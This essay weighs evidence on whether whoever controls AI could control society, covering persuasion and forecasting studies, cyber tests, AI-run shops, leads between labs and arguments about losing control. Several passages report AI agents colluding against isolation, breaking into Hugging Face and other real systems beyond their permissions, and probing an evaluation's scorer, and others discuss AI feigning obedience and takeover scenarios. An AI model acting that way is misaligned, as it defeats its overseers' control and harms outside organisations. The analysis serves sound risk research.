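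An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and a slowed one made about 12. Groups that made more claims, whether human or AI, changed more minds, and accuracy mattered much less. People who had heard many false claims were hardly more likely to think the other party had made things up.

These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning but don't refute their prediction. They thought speed mattered in few tasks, but it does matter in persuading strangers by text. The experiments don't support the idea that an AI can find words no human could have thought of, since at human speed it was only as good as a well-prepared debater. Some of the AI's lead may also have come from the researchers disabling copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. A real campaigner with a file of prepared answers might do better.

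### Whether giving to charity is acting against your own interest

In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p, about three times as much.

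Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why they wouldn't accept this kind of evidence. Commenting on an earlier study by other researchers, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, they pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. A few pence from a £1 bonus is a smaller sacrifice, and many of the donors were probably glad to make it. Asking for a donation is different from persuading soldiers to fire on a crowd or officials to falsify an election count, which a would-be ruler would need to do.

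The prediction about persuasion has survived partly because researchers can't ethically run a good test of it, which would mean trying to talk volunteers into ruining themselves. Fraudsters do this to people every day, so evidence that AI is better at it than humans may appear in crime figures before it appears in any experiment.

### How long the influence lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again. For the policy proposals, this was usually about ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

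Persuading someone once therefore brings very little lasting power. Weekly conversations might bring more, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to ordinary chatbots that often, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. They also paid participants to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger, which few voters would do unpaid. A friend or a family doctor might be much harder for an AI to beat.

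Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns might have better systems than poor ones, or every campaign might use the same few systems, whose makers could influence the result by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. The second possibility is closer to the claim that whoever controls AI could control society, because giving all users equal access would not prevent it. They add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer ones.

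### Forecasting political events

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup in which anyone can predict things like the price of oil or whether an American state will restrict data centres. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

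Many people who enter the cup hardly take part, so winning it is less impressive than it sounds. In the spring cup, a bot that Metaculus ran on an ordinary Claude model ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans. But *AI forecasting in 2026* shows that it also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, in the lower half. The best human forecasters don't necessarily enter, and the cup covers only four months at a time. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the start-ups, compares such tournaments to "exhibition results".

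A separate Metaculus competition is a better test of the prediction. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The scores below are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
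| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction, professional forecasters were well ahead of the bots. By the summer of 2026 the two teams were nearly level. In the spring, according to Metaculus, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and the professional team did better on 64% of the questions. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which brought the averages close together. In the summer, only four professionals beat every bot.

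The prediction has held so far, because the bots have matched good human teams but not beaten them. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right about a ceiling near that level if the bots stay there, and Alexander will look right if the bots start to outperform the teams. Two seasons aren't enough to tell, because the change between them was small enough to be luck.

Wilson also found that adding bots doesn't always improve a team's forecasts. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. Someone with a million copies of an AI wouldn't get a good forecast by averaging their forecasts if those were mediocre.

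AI did slightly better in another comparison, ForecastBench, a leaderboard that ranks AI systems alongside expert human forecasters known as superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the scores of several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from those of the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the leaderboard in 2024. The organisers estimated how they would do against newer systems on newer questions, and say this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

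In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement. It says the human forecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams. It also suspects the AI systems of copying the current market prices that ForecastBench shows forecasters. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are fair criticisms.

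Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared the forecasters on the ForecastBench leaderboard with the market price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 had done worse than they would have by repeating the price, and none had clearly done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both came close. This weakens the case that AI has overtaken people, but it doesn't make the people look any better. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that forecasts on questions like these can't be improved much, at least once a market price reflects what traders know.

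### What a good forecast is worth

Some people have made money from AI forecasts. A co-founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander recounts a similar story from a founder he met and says he believes it. Turning $35 into $1.94 million takes nearly 16 doublings. A gambler who bet everything on each of 16 fair coin tosses would have about one chance in 65,000 of doing as well, so if a million people gambled like that, about 15 would succeed by luck. We hear about the winners, so it is hard to say how much of this return came from skill.

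FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, has had more modest results. The Hindustan Times reports that the company's $100,000 of bets on Kalshi gained 6% from June to early September. That is a good return, but $6,000 is far too little to bring political power. The profits also depend on finding people to bet against. In *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News), Preseen's other co-founder predicts that AI forecasters will soon dominate these markets. If they do, each will have fewer human mistakes to profit from.

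For someone seeking power, the lower cost may matter more than the accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. A government could buy forecasts about every mayor and general in the country. But its opponents could do the same, and Liang's victory suggests that they wouldn't need much money, so the forecasts would give no one in particular much power.

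A ruler also needs a different kind of forecast from the ones in these competitions, such as whether the army will stay loyal if he arrests the opposition leader, and how much the arrest would change the odds. Alexander calls this a conditional question in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He says AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI had improved but was probably still behind the best superforecasters.

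Even an AI that answers ordinary forecasting questions well will find it harder to learn from conditional ones, such as what would happen if a ruler arrested someone. If the ruler doesn't make the arrest, nobody finds out what would have happened, so the forecast can't be checked.

### Breaking into computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI systems can break into and take over simulated company networks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack of this kind, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it reported that AI systems were improving at its cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend suggested.

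The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the AI faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests demonstrate real skill, but they can't show whether an AI could get into a well-defended bank or stay there after being detected.

Between 11 and 13 July, a large number of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The delay is a reason to doubt how well those who run AI systems control them.

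METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents cooperated far more than anyone had intended, but some 500 didn't take part, so a large group of AI agents doesn't automatically act as one.

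The agents gained access to a real company's systems, which is stronger evidence of their abilities than any simulation could provide. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. They don't appear to have sought money or influence, and there is no sign that they gained either. They had no authority over anyone at Hugging Face, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it realised they were its own. A person controlling the same agents could have chosen a more useful target, but would have had the same difficulty turning a break-in into a lasting gain.

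At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, the earliest of them in April. During badly configured tests, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, which the developers hadn't meant them to touch. An intruder can do a lot of harm in a few days, but the owner can usually lock the intruder out and repair the system.

### Helping beginners in a laboratory

An AI that could talk untrained people through difficult physical work might make them dangerous. Hong and colleagues tested part of this idea in a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI chatbots and the internet, and the other only the internet.

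Only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core tasks, or about four people and five respectively. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. Participants with AI also tended to get a little further before they got stuck.

The result fits the view that physical skill is hard to pass on in words. Someone can read perfect instructions and still contaminate a sample, and a chatbot that can't see the bench may not be able to identify what went wrong. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Most participants didn't become skilled enough to finish the task, and with so few successes, different results from a handful of people could have changed the comparison. The models also date from the middle of 2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar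 trial with the models of 2026.

### Running a shop

Running a business is a more ordinary way to gain power, and it requires an AI to deal with customers and suppliers for weeks. In an early 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose what to stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people filled the shelves.

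The AI system lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It once turned down $100 for soft drinks that it could have bought for about $15. It also told some customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist.

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried again later that year with newer models. They gave the AI better tools for tracking its stock and costs, and appointed another AI as its boss. The shop then made a profit in most weeks and opened branches in other cities. The improvement came partly from better models and partly from ordinary business procedures, such as checking what an item costs before quoting a price, and Patel's automated firms would need both.

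Staff could still talk the AI into bad deals, and outsiders found it even easier. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal described a version of the shop in its own newsroom, where journalists persuaded the AI to give its stock away. The AI boss stopped the giveaways. A journalist then produced forged documents saying that the company's board had suspended the boss, and both AIs accepted them. The shop went back to giving everything away and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

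The AI had most of a shopkeeper's skills by then, but it couldn't keep control of the shop because it couldn't tell who had the right to give it orders. Human employees fall for forged instructions too, though most would have called a board member before giving away a games console. Later models may be harder to fool, but the experiment in which a newer version of Claude raised three times as much for charity as professional canvassers didn't test this. It measured only how well the model could persuade other people.

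A more competent AI shopkeeper would still depend on people to deliver the goods and to let it use a bank account. When Project Vend made a profit, the money belonged to the companies that had set it up.

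## Whether a controller could keep the power: rivals, governments and the AI itself

Anthropic and Andon Labs could keep the shop's profits because nobody else was trying to take them. But someone who used AI to gain control of a society would face many challengers. Rival companies might build AI that was just as good, a government might take over the company or its AI, and the AI itself might stop obeying if it became capable enough.

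### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

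A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models, because the next model to take the lead is sometimes also its own. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models includes two consecutive ones from OpenAI, o3 and o3-pro.

A controller's opponents might not need the best model. They could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best of these have been four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. They score 8 points lower, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Opponents would still have to pay for computers to run a large model, but Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

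The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on public tests with those on tests whose questions are secret, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a gap measured at four months would be closer to eight. The gap also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for hacking, a skill that matters more to someone seeking power than most of what the general index measures.

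Leads between countries have been longer. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14.

These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. A company may have a better model that it hasn't released. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. Rivals who judge their position from public scores could think they are closer to the leader than they are.

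### Kokotajlo's case for a gradual takeover

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that leads this short might still allow a decisive strategic advantage, even though rivals just behind the leader could combine against it. If the future is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano has predicted, Kokotajlo thinks there is still at least a 30% chance that a single project will become able to take over the world if it chooses to.

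Kokotajlo supports this by imagining wars between different decades. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and he guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly that much advantage over the entire world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He concludes that at several points in the last 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. No country was ever that far ahead. But if history ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it ran 100 times faster, about four months would be enough.

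Germany would have found it easier to beat the armies of 1910 than to govern everyone they defended, which would have required millions of loyal officials. In this respect the argument made by Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, works better for AI than for Germany, because an AI workforce might supply the officials too.

He overstates how much a short lead would be worth. He says a six-month lead would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at the speedups he considers, 10 to 100 times, it would be like only 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to be worth 30 years, history would have to run 60 times faster. A four-month lead would require a speedup of 90 times, and a seven-week lead more than 200, which is well outside his range.

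He also answers the objection that a leader would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project can use all the published discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the leader only has to keep more secrets than anyone else. Suppose that each month the rest of the world publishes 100 discoveries, the leader makes 12 secret ones, and the runner-up makes 10 secret ones. After a year the leader has 1,344 discoveries to work with and the runner-up has 1,320, even though the leader made only about a tenth of all the discoveries.

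The leader isn't very far ahead, though. The runner-up gains 110 discoveries a month, so it could make up a gap of 24 in about a week. If nobody published anything, that would take nearly two and a half months. Secrecy therefore gives the leader much less of an advantage when most research is public. Kokotajlo adds that the gap would grow faster if each discovery made the next one easier.

A controller would also have to keep rivals from copying its technology. England tried to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad and failed. Kokotajlo thinks that secrets are easier to keep in an AI company than in a whole economy, and that leaks wouldn't become ten times more frequent just because research became ten times faster. He expected that investors or a government might support the leading project for about five years, so that it wouldn't have to sell anything a rival could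 copy. So far, though, the leading companies have sold access to most of their models, and competitors can train their own systems on the models' answers, a technique known as distillation.

Other countries might pool their research to catch up. Kokotajlo replies that AI research is harder to pool than trade because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also says a successful coalition would be another project that might gain a decisive advantage. Such a coalition could still dominate everyone outside it, but its power would be shared among several governments rather than held by one person.

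### What a four-month lead could be worth

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated from METR's data that the length of task AI systems can complete four times out of five was doubling every 4.2 months. If capability doubles every four months, a rival four months behind is behind by a factor of 2. But suppose the leader's AI then makes research ten times faster. Capability now doubles every 12 days, so the leader fits ten doublings into four months:

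$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

More generally, for a lead of *L* months and research that runs *s* times faster than now, the leader's advantage is

$$2^{\,L \times s / 4}$$

| Speed of progress | 7-week lead | 4-month lead | 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.3 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 times faster | 1.7 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 times faster | 4 | 32 | 430 |
| 10 times faster | 16 | 1,024 | 185,000 |

A factor of 2 wouldn't be enough for conquest, but a factor of 1,024 might be, if it means that the leader's AI can complete projects that take a person four years while the rival's AI can handle only a day's work.

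The larger numbers assume that the leader speeds up first and the rival gets the same boost only when it reaches the same level, four months later. If everybody sped up at once, perhaps because the leader sold its AI to other laboratories, the leader would still be ahead by a factor of 2, but its lead in time would shrink from four months to 12 days. So the size of the lead depends heavily on whether a company keeps its best research tools to itself.

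A thousandfold advantage in capability may also bring a much smaller advantage in a contest. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, points out that many problems become exponentially harder as they grow. If planning one move further ahead doubles the work, then a thousand times as much computing allows planning only ten more moves ahead. He concludes that predicting rivals' actions slightly better isn't enough for dominance, which would require orders of magnitude more computing than anyone else has.

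But Takahashi doesn't think this makes dominance impossible. A project might get ahead temporarily by luck, for instance by acquiring a lot of computers at the right moment, and make its position permanent before the others caught up.

### Whether progress is speeding up

Progress has sped up once already. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and notes a 40% acceleration in METR's measurements that October. Around that time, companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A 90% acceleration roughly matches the second row of the table, where even a seven-month lead is worth only a factor of 11.

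Since September 2024, the top score on the index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. During those two years, AI did more and more of the work at the companies that build it. If AI were already making research several times faster, the line would probably have bent upwards.

There are signs that AI is already helping to develop AI. A study by Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa, listed on Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee* page, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of working days on which contributors added very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8%. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic based those figures on ratings by its own models, and a company can write far more code without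 learning how to build a much better model.

A straight line is weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems. Research usually gets harder as people make the easier discoveries, so AI's help may have kept progress from slowing. An index can also rise in a straight line while the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every few months, because the two use different scales. METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so one of the best tools for detecting acceleration no longer works well on the newest models.

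The evidence so far shows that AI progress nearly doubled in speed once and has been fast but steady since. Nobody has measured anything like the tenfold acceleration that would make a four-month lead decisive. If such an acceleration began, people outside the leading company might have only a few months to notice.

### What governments can do to AI companies

An AI company can be years ahead of its rivals and still have to obey its government, which can find and cut off the chips, electricity and buildings the company needs, and arrest its executives. Luuk argues that the danger from AI depends less on how intelligent a system is than on how much critical infrastructure it controls. Governments license power stations and patrol borders, so they start with far more control of infrastructure than any AI company has.

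The best-known power struggle so far between an AI company and a government began over how Claude could be used. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might expose the armed forces to sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that it said included similar limits. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

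The government could punish Anthropic, but the company kept its restrictions and stayed in business. Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, which suggests that even a hostile government couldn't easily stop using it immediately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that an organisation may keep the authority to shut an AI system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards.

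The government's greatest advantage was that it could go to another supplier. If Anthropic had been the only company with capable AI, refusing would have given it much more leverage, but the government would also have had a much stronger reason to seize the company.

Relations were friendlier in September, when Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Neither side made the other do anything it strongly opposed, so the accord is weak evidence of who would win a real conflict.

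This evidence makes it hard to believe that an AI company could soon rule the American government. It doesn't refute the claim that whoever controls AI could control society, because the government might become the controller. The two uses that Anthropic refused, watching citizens and replacing soldiers, are two of the things a would-be dictator most needs. If a government can get these capabilities from any of several companies, competition protects the public from the companies' owners but not from the head of state.

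However, the officials who make up a state can oppose one another. The judge who blocked the measures against Anthropic works for the same government that imposed them. As long as judges, legislators and generals can still overrule a president, a state's control of AI doesn't give any one person control of society. Anyone who wanted that control would first have to defeat these officials, and Davidson and colleagues' scenarios mostly describe how that might happen.

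### The slow chief executive

Aguirre thinks the winners of all these contests would soon lose the power they had won. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, summarises the central comparison of Aguirre's *Control Inversion* in his newsletter, *Import AI 435*. It likens a person controlling advanced AI to a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of the speed of his company. While he sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. An hour's meeting with him takes up more than a working week of the company's time. The staff mean well, but they can't wait for him, so they find ways to route decisions around him until the company more or less runs itself.

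A factor of 50 is within the 10 to 100 range that Amodei expects, and Aguirre has written elsewhere that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. A president with such a system might receive a thousand recommendations in one morning and have time to read only three carefully, so he could approve them all only by accepting most without careful review.

In the abstract of *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, Aguirre says a person has meaningful control of an AI only if he can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people would lose this control even over a perfectly well-meaning superintelligence, because they couldn't follow what it was doing. If it had goals of its own, they would also be competing with something faster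 and better at strategy. Companies in a race also have a strong incentive to skip precautions. Winning that race would "merely determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world."

He grants that engineers might be able to build a controllable superintelligence, but only if they could prove mathematically how its components would behave and expanded its abilities gradually. He says this would require AI developers to reverse almost all of their current priorities.

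The comparison makes a persuasive case that no ruler could check most of what a fast AI workforce did. But rulers have never checked most of what their officials did either. A king who decides on war and peace and leaves the rest to his ministers is still in control, provided that they tell him the truth and stop when he tells them to. The important items on Aguirre's list are therefore the abilities to change the AI's goals, override it and shut it down.

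The company in the comparison also has reasons to hurry that an AI might lack. Its staff want to get on with their work, and it will lose customers to a competitor if it is slow. An AI without ambitions of its own might wait for an answer as long as its owner liked. Aguirre is probably still right that competition would push people to give up control, because an owner who made the AI wait would lose business to less careful rivals. But a ruler who had already beaten his rivals would not face that pressure and could make his AI wait.

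*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as something that individuals and groups can lose in varying degrees, and finds that AI far less capable than a superintelligence can cause such losses. For example, an official who signs whatever the software recommends has already lost some control, though he might regain it by reading the file himself.

### Whether people can control what is more capable than they are

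Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has worried that there are few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, replies that people control more intelligent things all the time. Countries and large corporations know more and can do more than any individual, and can cause enormous harm, for example by starting a war, but people have mostly managed to steer them, if imperfectly.

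Bowkis doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because individuals have controlled such bodies only by turning one powerful body against another, as when governments impose sanctions on a country or the European Union regulates social media companies. He suggests doing the same with AI. In a method called debate, two equally capable systems argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. This might keep both honest if it is easier to refute a lie than to tell a convincing one. He admits that people may not be able to judge an argument between two systems much cleverer than themselves.

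Countries and corporations may also be easier to control than AI, because they consist of people, who think at human speed and can refuse to go along. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines what happens to checks on authority when one side is far more capable. The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies and expected them to step down afterwards. Arrangements like this worked for a time but tended to expand once the conditions that supported them weakened. In those cases the powerful were only somewhat more capable than everyone else and lived among them, whereas social pressure might not affect a superintelligence. People might also keep handing it more decisions simply because its decisions were better than theirs.

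The paper considers whether a superintelligence might choose to accept correction because it needed people's trust to govern well. That might work for as long as it needed their trust.

Bowkis's method could also fail if the systems set against each other cooperate, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. A controller could reduce the risk by using AI from different developers or giving the systems opposing tasks. In a democracy, this would mean having several companies, agencies and courts that run their own AI and have reason to report on one another. Someone who wants to rule alone would find this much harder, because any group strong enough to check his AI could probably check him too.

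Luuk thinks that locks and permissions can help keep an AI under control. An AI that talks an engineer into helping it may still need a second person's key. He concedes that these safeguards are useless if the AI gets round them and starts using the machines it has captured before anyone can respond.

### Powerful AI without powerless people

Even if the controller lost control of the AI, humans wouldn't necessarily become powerless. Bales considers the possibility that AI systems would force people to work for them or stop people from interfering. For this to happen, the systems would have to fall into what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where they are strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that they can do all the work better themselves and have nothing to fear from people. Systems that strong would have little reason to order people about.

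Even within the zone, an AI might prefer to trade. Countries often buy what they could try to seize, because war is expensive and they might lose. If an AI attacked people, they could try to shut it down, and they would have other AI systems to help them. Bales thinks they might even form alliances with some AI systems against others. He also cites evidence that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that a country with many trading partners depends less on peace with any one of them.

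The other danger is that AI systems would take the resources people need, which a superintelligence might still do even if it had no use for human workers. Bales thinks this risk depends largely on how ambitious the systems' goals are. He contrasts a system that gives advice on a particular share purchase within the next minute with one that tries to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means. The first needs hardly any resources, while the second could always use more, including the land where people grow their food. People might then lose the ability to live decent lives, which he calls incapacitation, even if the AI never gave them an order.

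Bales guesses that future AI systems won't want power insatiably, but he says that the question is unsettled and that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's pessimism would be largely justified if their assumptions held. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that AI with goals different from ours would most likely cooperate with people or avoid them. But the patterns it relies on come from groups that have power over each other, and in Bales's extreme cases people have almost no power over the AI.

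These arguments give humanity some reason for hope, but they give much less to someone who wants to rule through an AI. If the AI took over a country's electricity industry and paid fair prices for everything it needed, most people might be no worse off, but the person who had planned to rule through it would have lost his main source of power, even if he could still make a good living.

### Why a dictator would find it harder to check his AI

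Someone who uses AI to seize power may make it easier for the AI to seize power later. To carry out the plan, he would have to give it command of weapons, access to government computers and permission to keep secrets. He couldn't ask auditors, journalists or the courts to watch it, because they would also try to stop him. He would have removed most of the people who could stop the AI if it tried to take power for itself.

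One argument that a ruler could keep control of his AI systems is that they would already have passed a severe test of obedience if they had conquered a country at his request and then handed it to him. This would be fairly strong evidence of loyalty if they no longer had any use for him. But a human figurehead could be useful to them for a long time, since citizens might accept his orders and foreign governments could negotiate with him. The ruler would see the same obedience in either case, at least until he gave an order that the AI systems didn't want to follow.

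Seizing power might also end the race between companies in his own country, which would give him more time to test the systems and remove any that seemed unreliable. But it wouldn't end the race with other countries, and unless he was far ahead of them too, he would still be under pressure to let the AI make decisions faster than he could check them.
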